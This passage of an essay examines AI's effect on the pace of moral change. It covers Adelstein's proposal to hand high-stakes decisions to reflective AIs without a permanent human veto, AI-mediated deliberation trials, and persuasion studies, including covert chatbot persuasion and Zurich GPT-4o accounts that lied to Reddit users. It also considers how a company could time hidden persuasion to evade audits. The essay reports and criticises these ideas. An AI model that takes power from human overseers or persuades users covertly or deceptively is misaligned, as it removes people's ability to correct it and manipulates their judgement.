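Some philosophers think human morality changes too slowly. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, uses the term "Moral Lag Problem" for everything that keeps people from being as moral as they could or should be. People inherited a moral psychology that favours those close to them, so they may grieve over one injured neighbour and feel almost nothing about a distant famine. This bias did less damage when people had little power to affect distant strangers. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, whom Klincewicz cites, argue that people with such limited sympathies and modern technology will eventually cause an ecological disaster or an apocalyptic war. They propose improving people's morals by biological means, such as drugs.

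Savulescu and Hannah Maslen later proposed an AI adviser that would let users give each of their values a weight from 0 to 1. The adviser would score how far each possible action upholds each value, from −1 to 1, multiply the scores by the weights, and recommend the action with the highest total. If a user gave legality a weight of 0.5 and environmental protection 0, breaking the law to save a forest would score 0.5 × −1 + 0 × 1, or −0.5, so the adviser would recommend against it however large the forest was.

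Klincewicz objects that such an adviser can't correct the lag, because it works from the values that cause it. His example is John, a racist who sees a police officer abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it. John sincerely gives fairness the highest weight, but he has persuaded himself that it doesn't apply to Chinese people in the same way, so the adviser can keep reminding him of fairness without changing what he does. Klincewicz prefers an AI that gives John arguments from moral theories such as Kant's or utilitarianism, and tells him plainly that he should report the officer.

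This would speed up moral change, but part of the method is troubling. Klincewicz expects the AI to succeed where people fail because it can exploit the "sometimes undue trust" people put in automated systems. The AI has persuaded John if he reports the officer because he followed the argument. But if he does it because he assumes computers are never wrong, the AI has bypassed his judgement, and another machine could use the same trust to make him more racist.

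### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

A more radical proposal would stop relying on people to change. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post in Forethought's newsletter, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), the pen name of blogger Matthew Adelstein, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He reasons that developers can aim for virtue when they build an AI, whereas evolution had no such aim for humans. He also argues that superintelligent AIs would understand difficult problems better than people do and could decide fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

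He wants these AIs to keep revising their values through moral argument, because an AI that preserved present-day values would also preserve any errors in them. Every past society seems to have committed terrible wrongs without noticing, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. He suggests that people today may be wrongly ignoring the suffering of wild animals, and that their descendants may ignore the welfare of conscious computer programs on a far larger scale.

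He guesses that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of one run on the correct theory, and that a future nobody steers would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Together, these estimates imply that the unsteered future, which he expects if humans stay in charge, would have less than 1% of the value that was possible. Anyone who accepts them will want to avoid almost any delay in moral progress that makes the unsteered future more likely.

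Adelstein doesn't want a handoff now. He would first require strong evidence that the AIs are aligned, good at philosophy, intelligent enough for the decisions they would make, consistent in their preferences and open to changing their minds. They should also have done well at smaller jobs, such as running a company. A handoff might happen through a formal transfer, or gradually as countries gave political rights to digital minds that came to outnumber humans. Forethought's interview with him also covers elected AI representatives, including a "President Claude".

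He answers the objection that a handoff would disenfranchise people by pointing out that voters already delegate to representatives and suggesting that humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs managed the rest of the cosmos. Governments could require AIs from rival developers to agree on a plan, to stop one company from seizing power. Ideally, a legal procedure would let humans take back control. He rejects a permanent human veto because he thinks the worst remaining moral errors are probably the ones people least want to correct. He compares giving people a veto over wiser AIs to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

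The chess comparison shows the weakest premise, that people could recognise an AI as better at ethics. Even a beginner can see that Carlsen is better at chess because he wins games, but ethics has no comparably clear measure of skill. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog takes up this problem and puts the odds at "maybe 60%" that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He rates current models' philosophy above that of most undergraduates but below that of doctoral students.

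One of Adelstein's proposals is to have philosophers grade the first AIs on how well they reason, then have the best of those grade the next generation, and so on. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, and the proposal relies on this. But mistakes could accumulate. If each generation had a 95% chance of choosing a sound successor, the chance that ten choices in a row were sound would be about 60%. The researcher Carl Shulman proposes training AIs to reason in different ways, testing them on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and putting the moral questions to the best performers. Adelstein concedes that good moral judgement may also depend on starting with the right intuitions. An AI could forecast well and still lack those intuitions, for example by not caring whether chickens suffer.

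An AI that reasons well might still conclude that it should look after itself, cooperate with other powerful AIs and ignore humans, who have little to offer it. Adelstein himself expects the right moral view to look "bizarre and alien". If a trusted AI recommended something that almost everyone found abhorrent, people would struggle to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or was misaligned.

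Adelstein's best reply is that humans haven't passed the test either. Nobody verified any president's moral competence, and he thinks even a moderately improved Claude would make better decisions than most presidents. That is fair, but presidents leave office, and their successors often reverse what they did. A reversible handoff would help only if people could tell when to reverse it, and the essay doubts that they could. Adelstein also expects competitive pressure to push societies towards a handoff anyway. This is close to what Christiano feared, because societies under such pressure may hand over power before anyone has checked Christiano's conditions.

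### Letting citizens set the pace together

Many people would reject both an imposed delay and a handoff, and say that citizens should choose the pace themselves. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) makes a version of this argument about AI development in general. She proposes a global citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. In a typical citizens' assembly, organisers pick members by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the evidence and make recommendations.

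In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a chair, recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on most abortions. About two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum in May 2018. The process gave people a shared occasion to argue and a date on which they would settle the law, but neither the assembly nor the government told anybody how fast to change their mind.

Public consultation on AI has started, though mostly on questions other than the pace of moral change. California opened an online consultation on AI to all its residents in May 2026. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the strongest support went to making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. The Citizens' Track on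 AI is campaigning to make local assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance.

Citizens can also help write a model's rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution for Claude, and the company trained an experimental model on the public's version. But Anthropic decided what to do with the results. For an assembly to decide, say, whether assistants keep memory on by default, a company or a regulator would have to commit to following its decision.

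Public deliberation can be slow too. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how American patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The result won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. The paper also discusses the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which holds that a democracy struggles to achieve mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation all at once. A referendum gives up much of the deliberation, for example, while an assembly of 100 people leaves out nearly everyone. AI might ease the trade-off by reading thousands of people's opinions and helping them find common ground.

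### Trials of AI-mediated deliberation

The best-known trial is by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings like votes in an election to select the leading statements. Members then ranked these and criticised the winner, and the system wrote a revised version.

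In one test, people in 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. In other groups, agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of members for and against a position, rose by about 8 percentage points after AI mediation. It did not rise when people only read and rated one another's opinions. Opinion moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority. However, minorities had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements, more than their average 29% share of members.

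The researchers then ran a virtual assembly of 200 people who mirrored the British population, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the machine couldn't check facts.

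Those are large changes for three hours of discussion. Tessler and colleagues tested whether slanted statements had caused the changes and found no significant link, though a test on so few groups could have missed a modest one. The changes may well reflect good deliberation, but they also show that a tool for deciding how fast values should change can itself change values quickly.

A newer experiment, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for caution. In it, 879 people divided $7,200 of real donations among nine charities, discussing three charities at a time in groups of three for five minutes. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, each group had one round without AI, one with an AI that summarised the discussion and one with an AI that stepped in when the reasoning seemed weak. Participants preferred having an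 AI, although neither AI significantly increased agreement, perhaps because groups already agreed so much.

The AIs did change where some of the money went. Compared with discussions without AI, the one that questioned weak reasoning reduced the Global Fund for Women's share by 5.5 percentage points, and the one that summarised reduced it by 3.8. Based on the transcripts, the researchers suspect that the AIs made unusual proposals more influential by repeating them. Many participants said the AI had made the discussion more inclusive, but people took turns about as unequally as before, which the researchers call an "illusion of inclusion". Their analysis of the charities was exploratory, and five-minute chats are very different from a citizens' assembly. But an assembly could easily miss the same problem if it judged its discussions by how satisfied its members were.

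### Using AI to decide on AI's influence

An assembly that uses AI to decide how much influence AI should have is relying on the thing it is supposed to judge. A model that makes slowing moral change sound slightly extreme in every summary could affect the decision even if the summaries contain nothing false. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the company that supplies the model would have an interest in the result.

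The choice of tool can also affect who turns up. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Suppose half of a population is sceptical, and sceptics accept invitations half as often as everyone else. Sceptics would make up a third of the assembly, so the people most likely to vote for a slower pace would be under-represented. Organisers could correct for this if they also balanced the membership by attitude to AI.

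*Habermolt* (2026) goes further than AI mediation by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It addresses a real difficulty, since AI mediators speed up the mediation but people still have to read, write and come back. But if citizens' AIs settle a question among themselves, the citizens may get a decision that fits their recorded opinions without having thought about the question. The assistants they have been using may also have influenced those opinions.

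Tessler and colleagues suggest ways to keep people in control of large discussions. Other AIs could criticise the AI mediator's summary, which would help people find mistakes but require them to trust more AIs. A thousand residents could instead start at 100 tables of ten. The system would combine the statements from each group of ten tables, then combine the ten results, and residents could check at each stage whether their views were still included.

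On this subject, organisers would probably be wiser to use human facilitators and limit AI to jobs that people can check, such as translation. If they wanted more help from AI, they would have to test the software in separate experiments before the assembly met, because comparing tables with and without AI at the assembly itself would take too many tables. Parisi and colleagues found their 5.5-point shift with 225 groups, and a comparison within an assembly of 100 people at ten tables would have little chance of detecting a shift that size.

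## How far talking with an AI moves political opinions, and for how long

Researchers have measured AI's influence on political opinions better than its influence on other values, because they can ask people how much they support a policy before and after talking to an AI. Two studies from 2026 matter most for how fast opinions change, and they seem to conflict. In one, AI models changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. In the other, a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks barely changed its users' opinions.

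### How AI caught up with human persuaders

AI has only recently become more persuasive than most people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found that AI was about as persuasive as humans on average. Results varied a lot with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

A 2025 study published in *Science* tested 19 models on over 700 political issues with more than 76,000 participants, according to *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the main experiment, a conversation moved people's opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale (Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*). That was 41% to 52% more than a single written message did, depending on the model. Models persuaded better when the researchers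 trained them to persuade or told them to pack in facts, but tailoring arguments to each person added little.

In the other study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, published in *Nature*, participants talked to an AI that supported a leading candidate in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed their preferences more than video ads usually do. Neither study showed whether AI could be more persuasive than a skilled human.

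### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested that in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the opinion experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

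| Human persuaders | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The best of the experts could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the ten policy positions themselves and had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research each. But none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who started out opposed to a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

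The choice of model also matters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with short videos of a human advocate. Velez and colleagues cite it as evidence that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than the other companies' models. If so, people who ask different assistants to argue for the same policy might end up with somewhat different views of it.

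Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text conversations between strangers. A canvasser may be more persuasive face to face, and a friend who messages you about an election already has your trust. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out, which stopped the human experts from pasting in answers they had prepared.

### Slowing the AI to human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap by bringing back 43 of the debaters for about eight hours of coaching. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points after coaching, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

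The researchers also limited how much text the AI could deliver in a given time. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. They made one version of the AI write replies of roughly the debaters' length and wait about 92 seconds before each. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

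Of these results, this one matters most for pace because it describes a limit that weakens persuasion without anyone having to judge the opinions involved. The limit cut the effect of a conversation by about 30%, from roughly 14 points to just under 10, while other content-neutral rules, such as disclosure requirements, do little to slow changes in people's values. An official could enforce the limit by counting words and measuring time.

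Applying the limit to every conversation, though, would also make people doing unrelated work wait a minute and a half for fifty words. If it covered only political conversations, American courts would apply their strictest test to it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of shorter replies from that of longer waits, because the restricted AI had both. And conversations ended after ten exchanges at most, so the slower AI couldn't compensate by talking for longer, as it could with a user at home.

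### The number of claims and their accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets an AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness. Participants' ratings fit this explanation too. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

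The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, to only four or five per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. The comparison of groups also shows only a correlation. More claims may persuade because each adds a little, because one is likely to suit the listener, or because a long list makes a case look strong.

False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Changing someone's mind with a false claim is closer to manipulation than to persuasion, so the measured effects mix the two. A limit on throughput would reduce both, including changes of mind that come from learning something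 true.

### Whether changed opinions lead to action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both people's attitudes and their actions, such as whether they signed a petition. Hackenburg and colleagues cite its findings that an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated, and that fact-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to act.

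In their last experiment, they therefore gave the AI a different strategy, which was to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude increased donations by 21.3 pence per participant and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

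Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people who give away part of a pound in a study may behave differently with larger donations. When the researchers gave the participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much the participants donated.

### What remains after five to ten months

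In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in the opinion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants, and 2,782 of them rated the same positions again. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

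The 14% figure is imprecise. The confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original effect. The researchers had also preregistered only the experiments, not the follow-up. Still, an effect that lasts for months suggests that participants weren't just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

Velez and colleagues' side test on social media gives a better idea of when effects fade, because they surveyed the same people repeatedly. They paid participants to raise the subject with a chatbot, which then argued that social media is good for mental health. The effect shrank from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks, was between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth week to the eighth, and was 0.03 in the ninth, too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the decline therefore came in the first month or so.

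Some changes last longer. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, a reduction that lasted at least two months. This may be because conspiracy theories rest on factual claims, and someone who has seen good evidence against those claims has little reason to believe them again. Support for a policy depends on many considerations, and the next day's news can easily bring different ones to mind.

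Repetition could offset the fading. Suppose someone has a similar conversation every six weeks, each one moves them by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains by the next. After enough conversations, their total shift would be about 17 points just after each one (10 / (1 − 0.4)) and about 7 points just before the next. This assumes that an argument works as well the fifth time as the first, which seems unlikely. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

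### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues tested repeated covert arguments in an experiment with 3,160 people. Eight weeks of covert argument about a basic income moved opinion about a tenth as far as one overt conversation did. It shifted votes by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the overt conversation.

The researchers' weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew, partly because people heard so little. In the covert group, 60% came across the topic, but only 44% ever got an argument for the side the researchers had assigned. Arguments against a basic income often began by acknowledging its benefits. The researchers had also told the chatbot to raise the subject "at most once per conversation, briefly", and only where it fitted.

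Low exposure explains only part of the difference. The covert instruction raised the share of people who got such an argument by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues therefore divided the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 to estimate the effect on people who got an argument because of the instruction. That effect was about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. A sentence or two about basic income in a chat about rent evidently moves opinions much less than a conversation devoted to basic income.

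Recent mentions may have mattered more. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations among the quarter of participants whose chats had offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey. Participants' choice of topics determined who was in this group, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits with an effect that fades within days.

Some users noticed the covert persuasion. The covert group felt more strongly than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.55 for the overt group. On a five-point scale, the covert group was also about 0.14 points less willing to keep using the chatbot and about 0.13 points less willing to recommend it to a friend.

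That is weaker evidence for market discipline than it appears. The covert group trusted the chatbot as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid everyone who had at least ten conversations a week, so usage was unlikely to fall much, and nobody knows whether unpaid customers would have left.

### From one conversation to an electorate

Suppose one voter in twenty has an overt conversation like the one in Velez and colleagues' experiment, and it moves those voters' support for a policy by 21 points. Support across the whole electorate then moves by 0.05 × 21, or about 1 point. More than 150 million Americans voted in 2024, so a campaign would need nearly 8 million such conversations to move a similar electorate by one point.

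If 14% of the change lasts, about 0.15 points would remain five to ten months later. A full point would remain only if about a third of all voters had the conversation, since 1 / (21 × 0.14) is 0.34.

The calculation assumes that all these voters start on the other side. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against whatever view each participant held, but a real campaign argues for one side and gains no votes from people who already agree. In their covert group, about 40% of participants opposed a basic income or were neutral. If a campaign for the policy reached similar voters at random, only that 40% could switch, and about one voter in eight would need to have the conversation to move the total by one percentage point.

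The 14% also comes from ratings of British policies on a 100-point scale, and votes on an American proposal might revert faster or slower. The example also assumes that ordinary voters would listen as closely as paid volunteers, that no opponent argues back, and that people who change their minds don't influence anyone else.

Whether a change in opinion persists matters less to a campaign than to anyone concerned with lasting changes in values. A campaign can hold its conversations in the last week before the vote, so most of the effect may remain on voting day, and it may not care what voters think a year later. But if an assistant makes someone more favourable to a basic income and the change fades within a few months, it has done little to change that person's values.

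### The case that experiments overstate the danger

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the threat to democracy, because they guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, similarly thinks getting people to listen is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but wouldn't transform a campaign.

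Tadepalli looked for effects in the 2026 midterms and found very little. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if the conversations had raised support by 21 points among everyone who replied, support would have risen by less than 0.4 points among all the voters texted.

He also points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads and Republicans paid for about 90% of the ads, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because an AI-generated ad isn't a conversation, polls miss for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads.

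Foreign influence campaigns have struggled to find an audience too. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far campaigns spread. According to Tadepalli, many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Campaigns and propagandists have to win people's attention before they can persuade anyone, but an assistant's developer already has it. Tadepalli's evidence therefore has little bearing on what OpenAI or Google could do with their own products. Their main obstacle is that people seldom raise any particular subject. On Velez and colleagues' platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations, abortion in 0.04%, and economic problems, which offered natural openings to discuss basic income, in 1.8%.

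Linch guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability is currently between an average person's and an average professional's. He gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. That seems reasonable for campaigns so far, but less convincing for small changes in assistants' answers, which could go unnoticed for years.

### The case that they understate what a company could do

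Velez and colleagues tested one short instruction on one issue, using a chatbot designed to be restrained. They changed only its instructions, but a developer can also train a model to persuade. In the *Science* experiments, training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. A developer could also change which sources an assistant draws on, or promote a general political outlook across thousands of topics rather than only when a single policy comes up.

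The participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks before the experiment began, and they knew they might encounter persuasive material. Someone who has confided in the same assistant for three years might be easier to persuade. In Velez and colleagues' data, the effect was larger among people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

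Ethical rules may also lead studies to underestimate how persuasive AI can be. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's test, paid contractors rated the arguments, and the model did better than about 78% of the human writers. In the other, researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, and the accounts reached about the 98th percentile of real users. Those accounts also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The two tests used different measures, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide to how much the rules matter. But a dishonest campaign would have no reason to follow the rules that bind most researchers.

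Even a tiny effect could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues estimate a 1-point shift in votes, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to change many results. But they chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on subjects such as abortion.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides in a campaign use the same few models, the companies that supply them can influence the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for. The companies wouldn't need to hide anything in a conversation. Cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, but they would still depend on what the supplier allowed.

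A company whose assistant argued harder would be easier to catch, and users might like its answers less. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had prompted a covert mention of basic income and generated new replies under the overt instruction. A reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the overt ones. Training an assistant for users' approval would therefore tend to weaken heavy-handed persuasion, unless the developer deliberately trained against that tendency.

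Outside researchers could also look for covert persuasion by asking an assistant the same questions every week and checking whether its answers become more political. They would probably detect a hidden instruction that affected every user. But a company could switch the instruction on for only some users, or only in the last few days before a vote, and an audit that sampled other accounts or ended before then would miss it.

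## Whether assistants change moral judgement as well as opinions

Someone can change their mind about a policy without changing their values. A voter who wants everyone to have enough to live on might oppose a basic income because she thinks people would stop working. If an assistant shows her good evidence that they wouldn't, she may switch sides while still caring about the same things. A change in how she judges right and wrong would matter more, because she uses the same standards to judge a neighbour, an employer and a war, so one conversation could affect her answers to questions that never came up in it.

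In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss the defence budget with a chatbot that argued for cutting it, one that argued for raising it, or a neutral one. All three chatbots gave the same facts. The average change in views on defence spending differed by 0.63 points on an eight-point scale between the two groups that heard an argument. Those groups showed no significant difference in their views on spending on national security, crime prevention, schools, science and the environment. If the conversations had changed how much people valued safety, their views on national security spending should have changed too, although the study may have been too small to detect a slight change.

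### Twenty dilemmas and two kinds of moral reasoning

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, looked for a more general change. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as a rule against killing (deontology), and the other argued for whatever led to the best overall outcome (utilitarianism). The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a randomly assigned chatbot and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time without help.

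The researchers separated the two kinds of reasoning with a method called process dissociation. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) explains the method with a car accident. A driver can avoid a mother and her child only by swerving into an old woman. Someone who follows a rule against harming people will refuse to swerve, while someone who counts the victims will accept swerving. In the matching version, the only place to swerve is full of children, so both people will refuse. Half of the 20 dilemmas are conflict dilemmas like the first version, and half are no-conflict dilemmas like the second.

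The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U. When they don't, they refuse on principle with probability D, and otherwise accept the harm. This gives two equations:

- Refusals in conflict dilemmas = (1 − U) × D
- Refusals in no-conflict dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the conflict rate from the no-conflict rate leaves U. D is then the conflict rate divided by (1 − U).

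Suppose Ana and Ben each refuse in 4 of the 10 conflict dilemmas. A simple count of refusals would give them the same score. But Ana refuses in all 10 no-conflict dilemmas, so her U is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and her D is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. Ben refuses in only 6, so his U is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and his D is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Ana cares a lot about both rules and outcomes, while Ben often accepts harm that does no good. If Ana talks to the outcome-based chatbot and then refuses in only 2 of the conflict dilemmas, her U rises to 0.8 and her D stays at 1. These scores would mean that she now gives more weight to outcomes and has not become less principled.

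In *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020) tested these scores on 1,010 people and found them too unreliable for comparing individuals. The method also gives every dilemma equal weight, although one is about swerving a car and another about killing the young Hitler to prevent a world war. Lyu and colleagues compared groups, though, and such errors can cancel out in group averages.

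The two groups started out almost identical. Right after the discussions, those who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than the other group, and those who had talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.98 higher on outcomes. Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73. Each chatbot had raised the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged.

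In Velez and colleagues' experiment, a single overt conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. Lyu and colleagues' participants had 20 discussions, so the larger effect in their study doesn't show that moral judgement is easier to change than opinion. That effect also doesn't seem to last much longer. About 59% and 74% of the gaps between Lyu and colleagues' groups remained after two weeks, while 60% of the effect on attitudes to social media in Velez and colleagues' side test remained after three.

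Lyu and colleagues take the persistence as a sign that people had absorbed the arguments. But memory could explain some of it, because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who decided after a discussion that the driver should swerve might remember that verdict without having changed how they think about harm. A follow-up with 20 new dilemmas would have been a much better test.

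### From dilemmas to policies

Lyu and colleagues' second study comes a little closer to such a test because it asked about public policies as well as the dilemmas. In it, 274 Americans either discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or judged them alone. They then rated 11 policies that their local government was supposedly considering, including abortion rights, gun restrictions, the death penalty and compulsory vaccination. But the standard set of dilemmas and the policies both covered abortion, torture and vaccination, so people may have carried over some of what they had just heard.

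The rule-based chatbot raised people's scores on rules, and higher scores were associated with less support for the policies. By raising these scores, the chatbot lowered support for abortion rights by an estimated 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, and support for most of the other policies by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The effect was statistically significant for agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and for willingness to vote for all 11. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant effect on policy views through people's scores on outcomes. Lyu and colleagues had expected this because two people who both care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy would do.

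The researchers calculated these indirect effects by multiplying two numbers. For abortion rights, the rule-based chatbot raised scores on rules by 0.63 standard deviations, and support was about 0.8 points lower for each standard deviation increase in that score. The 0.63 is reliable because people were randomly assigned to groups, but the 0.8 is only a correlation. Earlier research that Kunnari and colleagues describe found that religious people score higher on rules, and many of them oppose abortion for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The calculation may therefore attribute to the chatbot opinions that people already held. Comparing average support between the randomly assigned groups would provide stronger evidence.

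Lyu and colleagues presented all 11 policies as new, and the rule-based chatbot made people warier of both left-wing and right-wing proposals. They suggest that people who think in terms of rules feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow, so leaving the law alone seems safer. If the result holds up, a company that trained its assistant to reason mostly from rules might slow political change without favouring either party, and might never know it had done so.

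Ordinary assistants don't argue from a single moral theory for 20 dilemmas in a row, so the experiment is better evidence of what a one-sided assistant could do than of what Claude or ChatGPT does now.

### When the chatbot always pushes towards the middle

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied briefer conversations about less dramatic wrongs. They asked 53 young adults, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one act, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly, and in another, a teacher hits a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. Each participant then talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change their rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether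 they preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again straight after the chat, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

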